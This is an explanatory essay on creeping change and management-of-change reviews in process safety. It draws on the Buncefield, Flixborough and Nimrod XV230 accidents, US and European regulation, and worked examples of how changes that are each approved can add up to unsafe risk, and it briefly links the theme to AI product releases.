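# Creeping change and management-of-change reviews in process safety, and what they offer AI product releases

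## How a process plant is kept safe, and what creeping change is

Process safety is the branch of engineering that aims to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at sites that handle dangerous materials, such as chemical plants, refineries, fuel depots and offshore platforms. These sites rarely stay as designed. Operators replace equipment, raise output, work around faults and lose experienced staff, and the steel corrodes. Creeping change is a build-up of small changes that add up to a significant one, which nobody has assessed as a whole. The industry has procedures for reviewing individual changes, and a few for reviewing their combined effect. Developers of AI products may have a similar problem, since they ship many releases, each of which can give a product a little more freedom to act without a person's approval.

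### A tank that can overflow

When a petrol tank is being filled from a pipeline, the hazard (the thing that can cause harm) is the petrol, and the accident to prevent is an overflow.

Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot, north of London, was such a tank, with room for 6 million litres. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, which Britain's safety and environmental regulators published after the criminal proceedings ended, describes the tank's equipment in full. A gauge measured the level and showed it on a screen in the control room. Three alarms, set at successively higher levels, relied on that gauge. A separate switch, higher still, should have sounded its own alarm and closed the pipeline valves automatically. A wall called a bund surrounded the tank to hold any spill. All of these are safeguards, meaning any device, system or human action that prevents an accident or limits its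 harm. The supervisors count too, because somebody has to respond to an alarm for it to be of use.

Early on 11 December 2005, the gauge stuck while the tank was filling. The level on the screen stopped rising, and none of the three alarms sounded. The separate switch also failed because the maintenance contractor had not fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. The contractor apparently thought the padlock was only there to deter tampering. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the vapour exploded. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

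The tank had three alarms and a switch to protect against overflow, but all three alarms depended on one gauge. After the accident, the Process Safety Leadership Group, a joint body of regulators and industry, set out a stricter way of counting protections in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. Each protection layer must be effective, meaning it can detect the problem, determine what to do and act in time. It must be independent of every other layer and of the initial fault. It must also be auditable, so that people can keep checking that it has not degraded. Under these rules, an alarm that relies on the gauge does not count as protection against a failure of the gauge.

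Before counting layers, a team has to identify the ways the tank could overflow. It does this in a process hazard analysis (PHA), a study of what could go wrong in a process, what would follow and which safeguards are in place. (British documents sometimes use the same initials for a preliminary hazard analysis, an early screening step.) The most common method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The team goes through the plant drawings section by section and applies guidewords such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each. "More" level in the tank means an overfill. The team then asks what could cause one (a stuck gauge, a faster pipeline, a batch sent to the wrong tank), what would happen next and what would stop it. In *Plant modification / Change procedures*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the full HAZOP is the third of six stages, and the team carries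 it out on a "frozen" drawing. HSE also notes that a HAZOP identifies hazards but does not estimate their likelihood.

For likelihood, many sites use layer of protection analysis. It relies on the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a safeguard does not work when the plant needs it. Suppose, to take round numbers, that the gauge fails dangerously once in ten years, that the operator misses or mishandles a separate alarm one time in ten, and that the automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred. Then:

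overflows per year = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

That is one overflow in 10,000 years. If the alarm reads the same gauge, it fails whenever the gauge does, so it drops out of the product and the frequency rises to one in 1,000 years. If the shut-off is dead too, its PFD is 1, and the tank overflows every time the gauge fails. The figures used here for the gauge and the alarm are about the best that the Leadership Group allows a site to claim for an ordinary control system and an alarm that runs through it. In a full calculation, engineers add up the contributions of every fault that could start an overflow, and allow for circumstances such as the weather or whether people are nearby. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) explains that engineers also work backwards from a target frequency to the PFD that a new shut-off must achieve.

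The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent, and analyses have not always handled this well. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined seven studies that fuel-storage operators had submitted to HSE. Most used some data that was inappropriate or highly uncertain, and some treated dependence between the initiating fault and the layers inconsistently. So a result like "one in 10,000 years" deserves some suspicion even when the study is new.

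It deserves more as time passes, because every figure in it describes the plant as the team found it. Tank 912's gauge stuck 14 times between the end of August and the night of the explosion, or about 50 times a year, whereas the worked example above assumed one failure in ten years. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since the earlier episodes did not end in an overflow, but a study that assumed the gauge was reliable would have been badly out of date by that autumn. The Leadership Group advises anyone using its method to ask what it will take for their assumptions to stay true.

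### Who regulates

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers at hazardous plants through its Process Safety Management standard, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the surrounding public and environment through its Risk Management Program. Many plants are covered by both. In Britain, HSE and the environment agencies jointly enforce the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations as the "Competent Authority", and they investigated Buncefield in that role. COMAH began as the British version of the European Union's Seveso directives, which are named after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. The current directive, Seveso III, dates from 2012, and each member state enforces it through its own authorities. Offshore platforms come under separate British rules, but HSE inspects them too.

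### Where the term came from

The term creeping change became popular in the offshore oil and gas industry. In 2010 HSE launched Key Programme 4 (KP4), a series of targeted inspections. HSE's *Benefits of data management and data trending in the UK Continental Shelf* describes KP4 as an effort to improve how the industry managed ageing oil and gas infrastructure. By the time HSE reported, half of Britain's fixed North Sea platforms had reached or exceeded their design life, according to Energy Voice's *HSE reveal North Sea findings*.

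Cooper and Brooker, writing in *Offshore*, quote one of KP4's findings: "insufficient plans in place to manage the consequences of creeping change". Both are lawyers who had worked on the Buncefield prosecution, and they thought the KP4 findings closely matched the causes of that accident. The problem was therefore older than KP4, but KP4 made it a recognised topic. The Health and Safety Laboratory, HSE's research arm, had helped to analyse the inspection data. It went on to run industry workshops on creeping change and publish the papers that gave the term its usual definition. The Energy Institute, a professional body, then commissioned the laboratory to develop a keyword-led workshop for finding such changes.

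*Creeping Changes* (Goff, Wilday and Holroyd, 2015) defines creeping change as an accumulation of small changes that often go unnoticed but can add up to a significant one. Because the changes are gradual, the paper states, "no hazard identification study or risk assessment has been performed". It also describes them as "gradual, unseen and not planned". *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology* (Goff and Holroyd, 2017) repeats this nearly word for word.

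### Three different things under one name

Goff and colleagues sort creeping changes mainly by what has changed: ageing equipment, process conditions, infrastructure, ownership, workforce or culture. These categories are sensible prompts for a workshop, but asking what happened to each change at the time is more useful for judging whether reviews can catch creeping change.

Most hazardous sites operate management of change (MOC), a procedure for describing, reviewing, authorising and recording a proposed change before anyone makes it. A plant can still change a great deal through accumulated approved changes, each of which went through MOC. Other changes never reach a review because the person who makes them does not think of them as changes, does not want the paperwork, or is dealing with a fault in the middle of the night. Plants also deteriorate without anyone choosing it, as metal corrodes,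 spare parts go out of production, and the people who understood the old control system retire.

Accidents often involve more than one of these. *Learning from creeping changes* (Gyenes, 2020) describes a refinery fire in 2000 that began at a pipe fitting. Somebody had installed the fitting incorrectly in the 1950s, insulation then hid it, and nobody amended the drawings. Later modifications left the pipe without adequate support. In the 11 weeks before the fire, the operators tried 19 times to start the unit, and the repeated stress probably cracked the metal.

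The published definition suits deterioration and unreviewed changes, where nobody made an assessment or planned the outcome, but it suits accumulated approved changes badly. A change that has gone through MOC has a risk assessment on file, and it can hardly be "not planned", since Goff and Holroyd themselves describe MOC as the process of managing planned changes.

The same sources nevertheless count approved changes as a type of creeping change. Goff and colleagues warn that several MOCs can interact if reviewers do not examine their effects carefully. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) keeps the words "unseen and not planned" but, a few paragraphs later, lists "many or cumulative" MOCs among its examples. Gyenes's looser wording, in which people ignore minor changes or accept them as the new norm, does not quite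 fit an approved change either. The simplest way to resolve this is to read the missing assessment as an assessment of the combined change, since each step may have had its own.

The wording matters because the definition matches the evidence behind it. Goff and colleagues illustrate creeping change with four accidents, and three of them have little to do with approved modifications. Fuel leaks on the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft rose fourfold between 1983 and 2006, to about 40 a year, and nobody plotted the trend. NASA came to treat foam striking the space shuttle as routine. London Underground had some 800 small fires before the one at King's Cross that killed 31 people. The fourth accident, the Texas City refinery explosion of 2005, is closer to an approved modification, since company policy let managers place temporary trailers near hazardous equipment case by case, based on a risk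 assessment, and the assessment was flawed. Even there, Goff and colleagues identify the creeping change as 30 years of unquestioned acceptance.

Three small cases show where the definition works and where it fails.

The first is a corroded support. During an earlier HSE programme on the condition of offshore equipment, inspectors photographed a temporary refuge, the shelter that should protect a platform's crew for up to an hour in a fire or explosion. The structure beneath it had corroded too badly to carry the weight, and the refuge was resting on blocks. Goff and colleagues remark that nobody would install a refuge in that condition. This is plain deterioration and fits the definition exactly, except that somebody chose to put the blocks there, whereas nobody decided on the corrosion.

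Buncefield provides an example of an unrecorded workaround. When Tank 912's gauge stuck, supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, which they called "stowing". This restored the reading. They logged the fault only some of the time, and the operations manager did not know how often it was happening. Over three months, the site had in effect gone from having a reliable gauge to having one that needed repeated intervention, and no one had assessed the change. The definition fits here too, although "unseen" needs qualifying, because the supervisors saw the episodes they dealt with but nobody saw how many there were in total.

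Suppose a terminal raises the rate at which it fills a tank by 15% five times over several years, and each increase goes through MOC. Together, the five increases double the flow. If the operator once had an hour between the high-level alarm and an overflow, half an hour now remains, though no single increase took away more than about eight minutes. This example is invented, but large increases do happen. Throughput at Buncefield had quadrupled since the late 1960s, and much of that growth came in 2002, when a neighbouring terminal closed and its business moved to Buncefield. The COMAH Competent Authority does not describe the growth as a series of reviewed steps, and a jump as large as the one in 2002 is not creeping change.

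At the invented terminal, the changes were planned, managers approved them, and each has a risk assessment. Almost no part of the definition fits them, yet the tank has lost half of its margin. One of the usual remedies, recommended by Goff and colleagues, is an audit by "a fresh pair of eyes", because an outsider will notice what the workforce has stopped noticing. An outsider would notice the blocks under the refuge at once, but at the terminal would find an orderly file of approvals and would see nothing wrong without looking up the flow rate for which the designers originally set the alarm.

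## The management-of-change review, from Flixborough to current law

The approvals on file at the invented terminal come from a procedure, management of change, that barely existed fifty years ago. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Mundy explains it through the explosion at the Nypro works at Flixborough, in eastern England, which killed 28 people on 1 June 1974. Few people in the industry recognised the concept then, and Flixborough remains a very clear example of the kind of mistake that a review of a single modification ought to catch.

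### The bypass at Flixborough

An official Court of Inquiry heard 173 witnesses, and its report, the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), reconstructs the events in detail. The works made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. In one section, cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, flowed through six reactors at 155°C and nearly nine times atmospheric pressure (8.8 kg/cm²). Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before, so the liquid ran downhill. Short, wide pipes joined the reactors, and each pipe had a bellows, a pleated steel sleeve that lets pipework expand as it heats.

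On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor. By the next morning they had found a crack about six feet long. Managers and engineers met and decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe, and restart. Only the area engineer was seriously worried about restarting before anyone knew why the reactor had cracked, or whether the other five were cracking too. Nobody at the meeting saw the pipe as more than a routine plumbing job.

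The openings were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The two reactors also stood at different heights, so the fitters had to weld three lengths of pipe into a "dog-leg" and bolt it between the two bellows. The engineers calculated that a 20-inch pipe could carry the flow and that a straight one could withstand the pressure, but they made no calculation for the bent pipe. At working pressure, a thrust of about 38 tonnes tended to buckle it at the joints. Because its ends were out of line, the whole assembly also tended to turn, which loaded the bellows sideways.

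The bellows manufacturer's guide warned clearly against using two bellows out of line without adequate support. Nobody consulted the guide or the relevant British Standard. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Scaffold poles supported the pipe from below, but nothing held it down or stopped it from moving sideways. The area engineer had sketched a proper support, but nobody built it.

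Before restarting, the staff filled the system with nitrogen at up to 9 kg/cm² to look for leaks, but they did not test its strength. A strength test to the British Standard would have exceeded 11 kg/cm², the pressure at which the plant's relief valves opened automatically to release excess pressure. The Court thought such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and prevented the disaster.

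The plant restarted on 1 April and ran for about two months without apparent trouble. People often glanced at the pipe, and one witness noticed that it lifted slightly off its supports under pressure. At the end of May the operators shut the plant down to repair a leak elsewhere, and on 1 June they were warming it up again. During warm-ups, at least one technician would let the pressure climb a little above normal before venting the excess. This was harmless on the original plant because the relief valves would open long before anything broke.

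With the bypass in place, a rise in pressure was no longer harmless. Tests and expert evidence showed that the bellows could distort, and the pipe then fold in the middle, at pressures below 11 kg/cm². Nobody had changed the relief valves, but the new pipe could fail before they opened. At the midpoint between the Court's figures for 150°C and 160°C, the chance that distortion would lead to a complete rupture was low at 9.2 kg/cm², 50-50 at 9.8 and high at 10.5. The Court thought it quite possible that the pressure reached 9.2 or slightly more that afternoon, with the reactors hotter than when they had reached a similar pressure in the morning. The pipe folded and tore out both bellows, and the escaping vapour exploded at 4.53 pm. Eighteen of the dead were in the control room.

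Experts advising Nypro and the insurers disputed this account. Investigators had found a 50-inch split in a nearby 8-inch pipe, and these experts argued that the pipe had burst first, causing a small explosion that brought down the bypass. This would have required a jet of flame to heat the 8-inch pipe to about 900°C without anyone noticing or the water sprays going off, and the leak then to explode within seconds in the right place. The Court compared this to balancing ten billiard balls on top of one another. It preferred its own explanation, although that also relied on an unlikely event, and concluded that the 8-inch pipe had split in the fire afterwards.

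HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* still allows for the rejected theory that a fire on the 8-inch pipe caused the rupture. The dispute matters less than it might seem for the study of modifications, because all parties agreed that the main explosion followed the rupture of the bypass, and the bypass was close to collapse even in normal operation.

The Court concluded that the company had introduced into a well-designed plant "a modification which destroyed its integrity". It recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain any modification to the same standards as the original plant.

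Before the bypass was installed, staff at Flixborough had made another change. They sprayed cooling water on small leaks, and nitrates in the water attacked the steel and cracked the fifth reactor. Mundy doubts that even a formal review of the spraying would have caught this, since it would have needed both a chemist who understood the water treatment and an engineer who understood corrosion. But the Court attributed the disaster wholly to errors in designing and installing the bypass.

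### What the law requires

OSHA issued its Process Safety Management standard, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), in February of that year. Paragraph (l) of the standard, usually cited as 29 CFR 1910.119, covers management of change. The current text is in the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. Employers must have written procedures for managing changes to the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures of a hazardous process, or to the facilities that house it. These procedures must ensure that five matters are addressed before any change, and the bypass at Flixborough would have done badly on all five.

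| Matter to address | What happened at Flixborough |
|---|---|
| Technical basis for the change | Engineers checked the flow and the strength of a straight pipe, but not of the bent one |
| Impact on safety and health | The meeting treated the job as plumbing and did not discuss design problems |
| Modifications to operating procedures | At least one technician still let the pressure rise above normal at start-up, as on the original plant |
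| Time period for the change | The decisions that the Court lists from the meeting include no date for removing the pipe |
| Authorisation | Managers agreed to the change with no suitably qualified mechanical engineer on site |

The employer must also tell the affected workers about the change and train them before start-up. The employer must update any drawings, safe limits or operating procedures that the change makes out of date. A modification large enough to alter this technical information also needs a pre-startup safety review under paragraph (i). Before any hazardous chemicals enter the process, the reviewers must confirm that the equipment matches its design specification, adequate procedures are in place, the company has met the MOC requirements and the training is complete.

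In paragraph (l), OSHA leaves the employer to decide how to review hazards, who should take part and how much risk is acceptable. In guidance appended to the rule, OSHA suggests that a checklist and one authorised reviewer may be enough for a minor, well-understood change. A complex change may need a formal hazard evaluation and approval from operations, maintenance and safety. Operators can adjust temperature, pressure and flow within established limits, but going outside those limits counts as a change.

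The standard also exempts flammable liquids that are stored in atmospheric tanks and stay below their boiling point without chilling, so a petrol depot like Buncefield would probably fall outside it.

The EPA's parallel rule, 40 CFR 68.75, lists the same five matters in the same words. The main difference, in the text reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, is that "stationary sources" replaces "facilities". California goes further for its refineries. Under the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, a "major change" includes any alteration that introduces a hazard or makes one worse. Before a major change, a refinery must also review how the equipment could deteriorate, and look for ways to eliminate the hazard before relying on safeguards.

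European law treats MOC as part of the safety management system that operators of hazardous sites must have. *Management of change*, a position paper from the insurance broker Marsh, lists Seveso II (the predecessor of the current directive) as the European counterpart of OSHA's paragraph and HSE's guidance as the British one. Under the criteria in the Joint Research Centre's *Management of Change* (2017), inspectors who enforce Seveso across Europe should look for a clear definition of what counts as a change, a risk assessment in proportion to the change's complexity, named responsibilities, a check before start-up, and updated documents. The centre's definition of MOC covers changes to a site's organisation as well as its equipment.

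### A new pump, from request to close-out

Suppose a transfer pump has worn out and its maker no longer sells the model. An engineer finds a replacement that fits the space but has a larger impeller, the spinning wheel that drives the liquid. Marsh lists changes to a pump's type, maker or impeller size among those a site should normally review.

The engineer writes a short description of the proposal. An MOC approver, often a senior member of the operations staff, decides whether it should be studied. The site gives the proposal a number and assigns an owner, in this case probably a mechanical engineer, to manage its review.

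The next step is screening, in which somebody decides which specialists need to look at the proposal. Olsen (2022) warns in *Management of Change Reviews for Small Modifications* that a review will not happen if nobody identifies the need for it at this stage. A pump change obviously needs a pump specialist, and perhaps an electrical engineer for the motor. The process engineer, who would notice that a larger impeller can raise the pressure in the pipe downstream, is easier to forget. Olsen, a process safety consultant, therefore wants a skilled process safety practitioner to sign off the safety part of the screening.

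Once the engineers have settled the design, a risk assessment authority chooses how to examine it. Marsh recommends that this person be independent of the change. The usual choice is between a checklist and a full HAZOP, and a checklist would probably do for the pump unless the new pressure came close to a limit. In a HAZOP, the team would apply the guideword "more" to pressure and ask what happens if an operator closes a downstream valve while the pump is running. The new pump may be strong enough to burst the pipe, even if the old one was not. If the team asks for a smaller impeller or a larger relief valve, the engineers revise the design, and the team may have to review it again.

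The approver can then let the work proceed. The budget and the level of management that must sign are separate decisions. The Joint Research Centre expects a site's procedure to specify the level of approval for each type of change, and Mundy recommends that this level match the risk remaining after the review.

After the fitters install the pump, somebody checks it against the design, and the site amends the operating instructions and trains the operators. The approver reviews the whole file and authorises or refuses start-up. The operators on shift confirm that the authorisation is complete before they start the pump.

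The owner closes out the file only after staff have corrected the drawings to show what the fitters actually built, ordered spare parts, added the pump to the inspection schedule and finished any outstanding actions. Mundy suggests that managers count the permanent changes still open six months after installation. A temporary change also needs an expiry date.

This is a lot of work for one pump, and there is some disagreement about how much of it is worthwhile. Olsen argues that changes of every size need the same basic process, and that MOC is partly meant to slow people down. Mundy also wants rigour, but points out that a slow procedure can delay safety improvements and tempt people to bypass it. OSHA's allowance for checklists is a reasonable compromise if somebody can tell which changes are minor, but the managers at Flixborough wrongly thought that theirs was.

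### Replacement in kind

The engineer could skip the procedure if the new pump were a replacement in kind. OSHA's rule defines this as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Looking the same or doing the same job is not enough. Marsh is stricter and requires the new item to be identical to the old one. The Joint Research Centre likewise counts a part that is not identical to the original as a change.

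The two tests can give different results, for example when the same pump gets a seal made of a different rubber. If the specification names the rubber, the new seal is a change under either test. If the specification gives only the liquid, temperature and pressure that the seal must withstand, a different rubber that withstands all three is a replacement in kind under OSHA's definition but a change under the stricter test. Olsen would want a specialist to check the seal material before anyone decides.

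A valve with the same size, pressure rating and materials but a different maker raises a similar problem. It satisfies OSHA's definition unless the specification names the maker or includes a feature that the new valve lacks. Marsh would generally send a control valve or relief valve from a different maker for review, even a relief valve with the same size and opening pressure.

There is a good case for the stricter test, because people often compare the wrong features. Olsen describes a site that replaced obsolete pressure transmitters on a high-pressure gas line. The new ones measured the same range, so the staff assumed they were replacements in kind, but their bodies had a different pressure rating and several leaked. *When Is a RIK Not a RIK?* (2009) describes a plant that replaced a control valve with a newer model and classed it as a replacement in kind. The old valve had a separate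 transducer, the device that converts the control signal, while the new one had it built in, so the instrument connections also had to change. An incident followed several weeks later.

OSHA's definition therefore depends on how good the specification is. Almost any part can meet a vague specification, and an old plant may have lost its specification. OSHA allows employers to reconstruct missing information about a process's technology during a process hazard analysis, but until they do, staff may have little to compare a new part against. People can also misuse the exemption deliberately.

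### Changes to staff and organisation

The works engineer at Flixborough left early in 1974, and the company had not filled the post by the time of the explosion. The job of coordinating the engineers went to the services engineer, whose background was mainly electrical and whom the Court considered unqualified for the role. The Court believed that a qualified works engineer would have refused to restart the plant until somebody had inspected the other reactors. It recommended special care, while a post is vacant, with any decision its holder would normally make.

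Paragraph (l) covers chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but does not mention staff. Fairfax (2009), in *Management of Organizational Change*, a memorandum to OSHA's regional administrators, explained that reorganisations, job cuts and budget cuts need an MOC review only if they lead to a change in one of these five things. If job cuts leave too few operators to follow a plant's written procedures, the procedures have to change, so the cuts need a review. A cut to the maintenance budget also needs a review if it means less frequent inspections. Changes among head-office staff with no role in operations or maintenance do not.

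It is hard to say whether the vacancy at Flixborough would have triggered a review. Fairfax lists changes in staff experience as a possible trigger, but the works engineer's departure might not have changed any equipment or written procedure, so a manager could have concluded that there was nothing to review.

California separately requires a written assessment before a refinery reduces staffing, lowers the grade of its employees, changes shift lengths or increases employees' responsibilities by 15% or more. A team must assess the effects, and the refinery manager must certify the assessment. The requirement applies to changes lasting more than 90 days in areas such as operations, engineering and maintenance. The services engineer's extra duties might have met that test. On a plain reading, though, a refinery could increase someone's responsibilities by 10% three times without an assessment,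 even though the total increase would be about a third.

Some guidance is broader than the law. Under OSHA's *MOC System Design*, a company's procedure can cover a new maintenance contractor, a change in permitted overtime and the rotation of plant managers. The Joint Research Centre adds retirements and changes in ownership or management strategy. But according to Mundy, companies still do not manage organisational change consistently. Staff can resign at any time, and some kinds of competence are hard to measure.

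### One change at a time

The Flixborough bypass was one modification, and a competent review would very probably have exposed the fault. Paragraph (l) is well suited to preventing that kind of accident. It requires employers to examine the basis and effects of "the proposed change" before they make it, but it does not require them to consider earlier changes.

OSHA's appended guidance advises employers to keep copies of past changes where operators and PHA teams can find them, but it doesn't mention the person reviewing the next change. The EPA's rule has the same gap as OSHA's. In California, a PHA must include a review of the MOC documents completed since the last PHA, but the PHA team does this review, and the law requires a new or updated PHA only every five years. The MOC section of California's refinery rule does not require a review of past MOC documents.

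The European criteria come a little closer. Inspectors should check that operators control the effects of a change on other parts of the installation. The Joint Research Centre also counts restarting a long-disused section of plant as a change, because whoever modified the surrounding plant in the meantime may not have considered the disused section. This is a reason to look at earlier changes, but only when restarting such a section. Nuclear plants and offshore installations have separate rules, which may be stricter.

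Industry advice is not much firmer. *Effects from Changes May Take Years to Appear* (2023), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), tells plant staff to "be alert to the impact of incremental changes" but puts no specific duty on reviewers. Marsh's advice is inconsistent. It lists creeping change among the things a site may exclude from MOC, then urges staff to be willing to use MOC to assess it.

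ABS Group's *Change Assessment Issue* describes a site that installed a new oil cooler after a review that did not consider the cooling system as a whole. The site had already added many other coolers in the same way, and the system was overloaded on the first hot day. ABS Group's typical recommendations for such failures include better training and a list of issues for reviewers to consider. The list might help if it included the total load.

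A reviewer may look back at earlier changes without being told to, and "impact of change on safety and health" is broad enough to include how a change combines with earlier ones. But the duty to update documents after each change makes it easy to skip looking back. At the terminal that raised its filling rate five times, the fifth reviewer's up-to-date data sheet would show the flow rate that the fourth had approved.

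## Why changes that are each acceptable can be unsafe together

A reviewer compares a proposed change against a baseline, which may be the plant as the original hazard study described it or the plant as it stands today. The choice affects what the reviewer can notice. Both baselines are reasonable, but with either one the reviewer can miss an accumulation of approved changes.

### Comparing each change with the original study

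Take a petrol tank again, in a constructed example. The tank starts to overfill once in ten years. Three independent safeguards can prevent an overflow: an alarm to which an operator responds, with a PFD of 0.1, and two automatic shut-offs, or trips, with a PFD of 0.01 each. Then:

overflows per year = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That is 1 in a million per year. The company's limit is 1 in 100,000, so the tank has a tenfold margin.

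Over several years the site makes four changes, each doubling one of the four factors. Each reviewer starts from the original study, changes the one number the proposal affects, and compares the result with the limit. The table gives frequencies in overflows per million years, and the limit is 10.

| Change | Factor that doubles | Frequency found in the review | Actual frequency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
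| The tank receives twice as many deliveries | Overfilling starts 0.2 times a year | 2 | 2 |
| The operator takes on a second control desk | PFD of the alarm rises to 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| Technicians test the first trip half as often | PFD of the first trip rises to 0.02 | 2 | 8 |
| Technicians test the second trip half as often | PFD of the second trip rises to 0.02 | 2 | 16 |

(Testing matters because a trip that has failed silently stays dead until somebody tests it. Doubling the interval between tests roughly doubles the chance that it is dead when the tank needs it.)

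All four changes pass easily, but together they put the tank well over the limit. It is hard to say which approval was the mistake, because refusing any one of the four changes would have left the tank at 8, which is acceptable.

Adding up the increases would not have helped much. Each review found that its change added 1 overflow per million years. Adding four of these to the original 1 gives 5, which is well within the limit, but the true figure is 16 because the changes multiply. Rounding can hide even more. If the site records its figures only to the nearest power of ten, it records 0.02 as 0.01 and 0.2 as 0.1. None of the four changes then appears in the figures, and a team that redid the entire study would still get 1 in a million.

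The example is simplified, since every change affects the same tank and makes it less safe. On a real site, changes are spread over many hazards and some improve safety. Still, four changes to one tank over a few decades is not many.

### Comparing each change with the plant as it stands

One remedy is to update the study after every change and have each reviewer compare the new total with a fixed limit. The fourth reviewer would then start from 8, calculate 16 and refuse. Updating the study does not help if the reviewer looks only at the size of the latest step.

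Suppose, in a second constructed example, that a site counts any rise in risk of up to 30% above the present level as minor, and approves minor changes after a short checklist. Six such changes in a row give:

1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 4.8

The risk is now nearly five times what it was, though every reviewer correctly recorded a minor increase. If the tank started with a tenfold margin, the ninth change would use it up, and the rule would still allow a tenth or a hundredth. A stricter threshold only delays this. At 10% per change, the margin would last until the 25th.

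The invented terminal had this problem when its filling rate was increased five times. Comparison with the original study would have worked better there, since the fifth reviewer would have seen a flow twice the design figure. Reviewers who use a frozen baseline can readily spot repeated changes to one quantity, but they miss changes to several different ones. The safest approach is to calculate from the plant as it is now and judge the total against a fixed limit. The nuclear industry has formal limits on incremental risk, whereas OSHA leaves the limit to the employer.

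### Safeguards that stop being independent

Even an up-to-date calculation is wrong if the safeguards share a part. In a third constructed example, an alarm with a PFD of 0.1 and a trip with a PFD of 0.01 each have their own level sensor. If they are independent, both fail in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the cases where they are needed.

The alarm's sensor wears out, and an engineer proposes taking the signal from the trip's sensor instead. That sensor is newer and fails only 1 time in 100, so the alarm may become slightly more reliable. But whenever the shared sensor fails, both the alarm and the trip fail. The probability of losing both is therefore at least 0.01, ten times the figure obtained by multiplying their separate failure probabilities. On the tank with a second trip, this one change would use up the entire margin.

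None of the individual probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) has increased, so a reviewer who updates them all and multiplies them again will find nothing wrong. To find the problem, the reviewer has to know where each device gets its signal. A shared power supply or shut-off valve can cause the same problem, and so can a technician who makes the same mistake when calibrating both devices.

Two approved changes can also be unsafe together when the alarm and the trip share no hardware. Suppose the site requires that both fail together no more than 1 time in 100. One engineer proposes testing the trip a fifth as often, which raises its PFD from 0.01 to 0.05, and argues that the operator will still have the alarm. Both would then fail 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 of the time, which is acceptable. In the same month, a manager proposes giving the operator extra work, which raises the alarm's PFD from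 0.1 to 0.5, and argues that the trip will catch whatever the operator misses. On its own, this change would also give an acceptable figure, 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. With both changes in place, the figure is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, or 1 time in 40.

Each argument was sound when its author wrote it. Updating the baseline after each installation would not have helped, because each reviewer looked at the plant before the other change was installed. Goff and colleagues likewise found that problems often arise when many types of change happen at once, because the interactions are difficult to assess.

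A multiplication leaves out some interactions because nobody has yet recognised the hazard. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Zonal Hazard Analysis* guidance warns that a system may carry a fairly low risk when considered in isolation, yet create new hazards when installed next to another system. The ministry had lost an aircraft to such a hazard. Zonal analysis is meant to find these hazards by examining the systems on an aircraft, ship or vehicle together.

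### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 took on 22,000 lb of fuel from a tanker aircraft over Afghanistan. About 90 seconds later the crew received fire and smoke warnings, according to the Defence Secretary's statement to Parliament in BATTLESPACE Updates' *Parliamentary Questions* (2007). About six minutes after the warnings, the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

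The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, design flaws from three stages of the aircraft's history played a crucial part in the loss.

In about 1969, the manufacturer Hawker Siddeley fitted a cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air from one engine to start another. The duct passed through the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment that was beside one of the fuel tanks and also contained fuel pipes. BBC News explained that this should not have been a problem, because the crew used the hot air only to start engines.

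Around 1979, British Aerospace added a cooling pack for the aircraft's new electronics. The pack ran on hot air from the same duct, so the duct now carried hot air whenever the pack was working.

The RAF first added in-flight refuelling to the aircraft in 1982 for the Falklands War, and British Aerospace fitted a permanent system in about 1989. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *A "Normal" Accident* explains how this changed the effect of an existing safeguard. Relief valves released fuel outside the aircraft if a tank became too full. On the ground, the fuel fell harmlessly onto the tarmac. In flight, the wind blew it along the side of the aircraft, and some got back in through gaps between the panels. A tanker also delivered fuel faster and at higher pressure than a ground pump, which made overfilling and leaks more likely.

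Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling, and that a leaking pipe coupling was the next most likely source. The fuel collected in the dry bay, where the duct running along the bottom was hot enough to ignite it. According to the Defence Secretary's statement, the fuel probably reached the duct's metal through a gap between two types of insulation. The crew could not get into the bay to fight the fire.

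The relief valve worked as intended, but its designers had designed it for an aircraft that refuelled on the ground. At Flixborough, a change elsewhere in the plant had undermined the relief valves in the same way.

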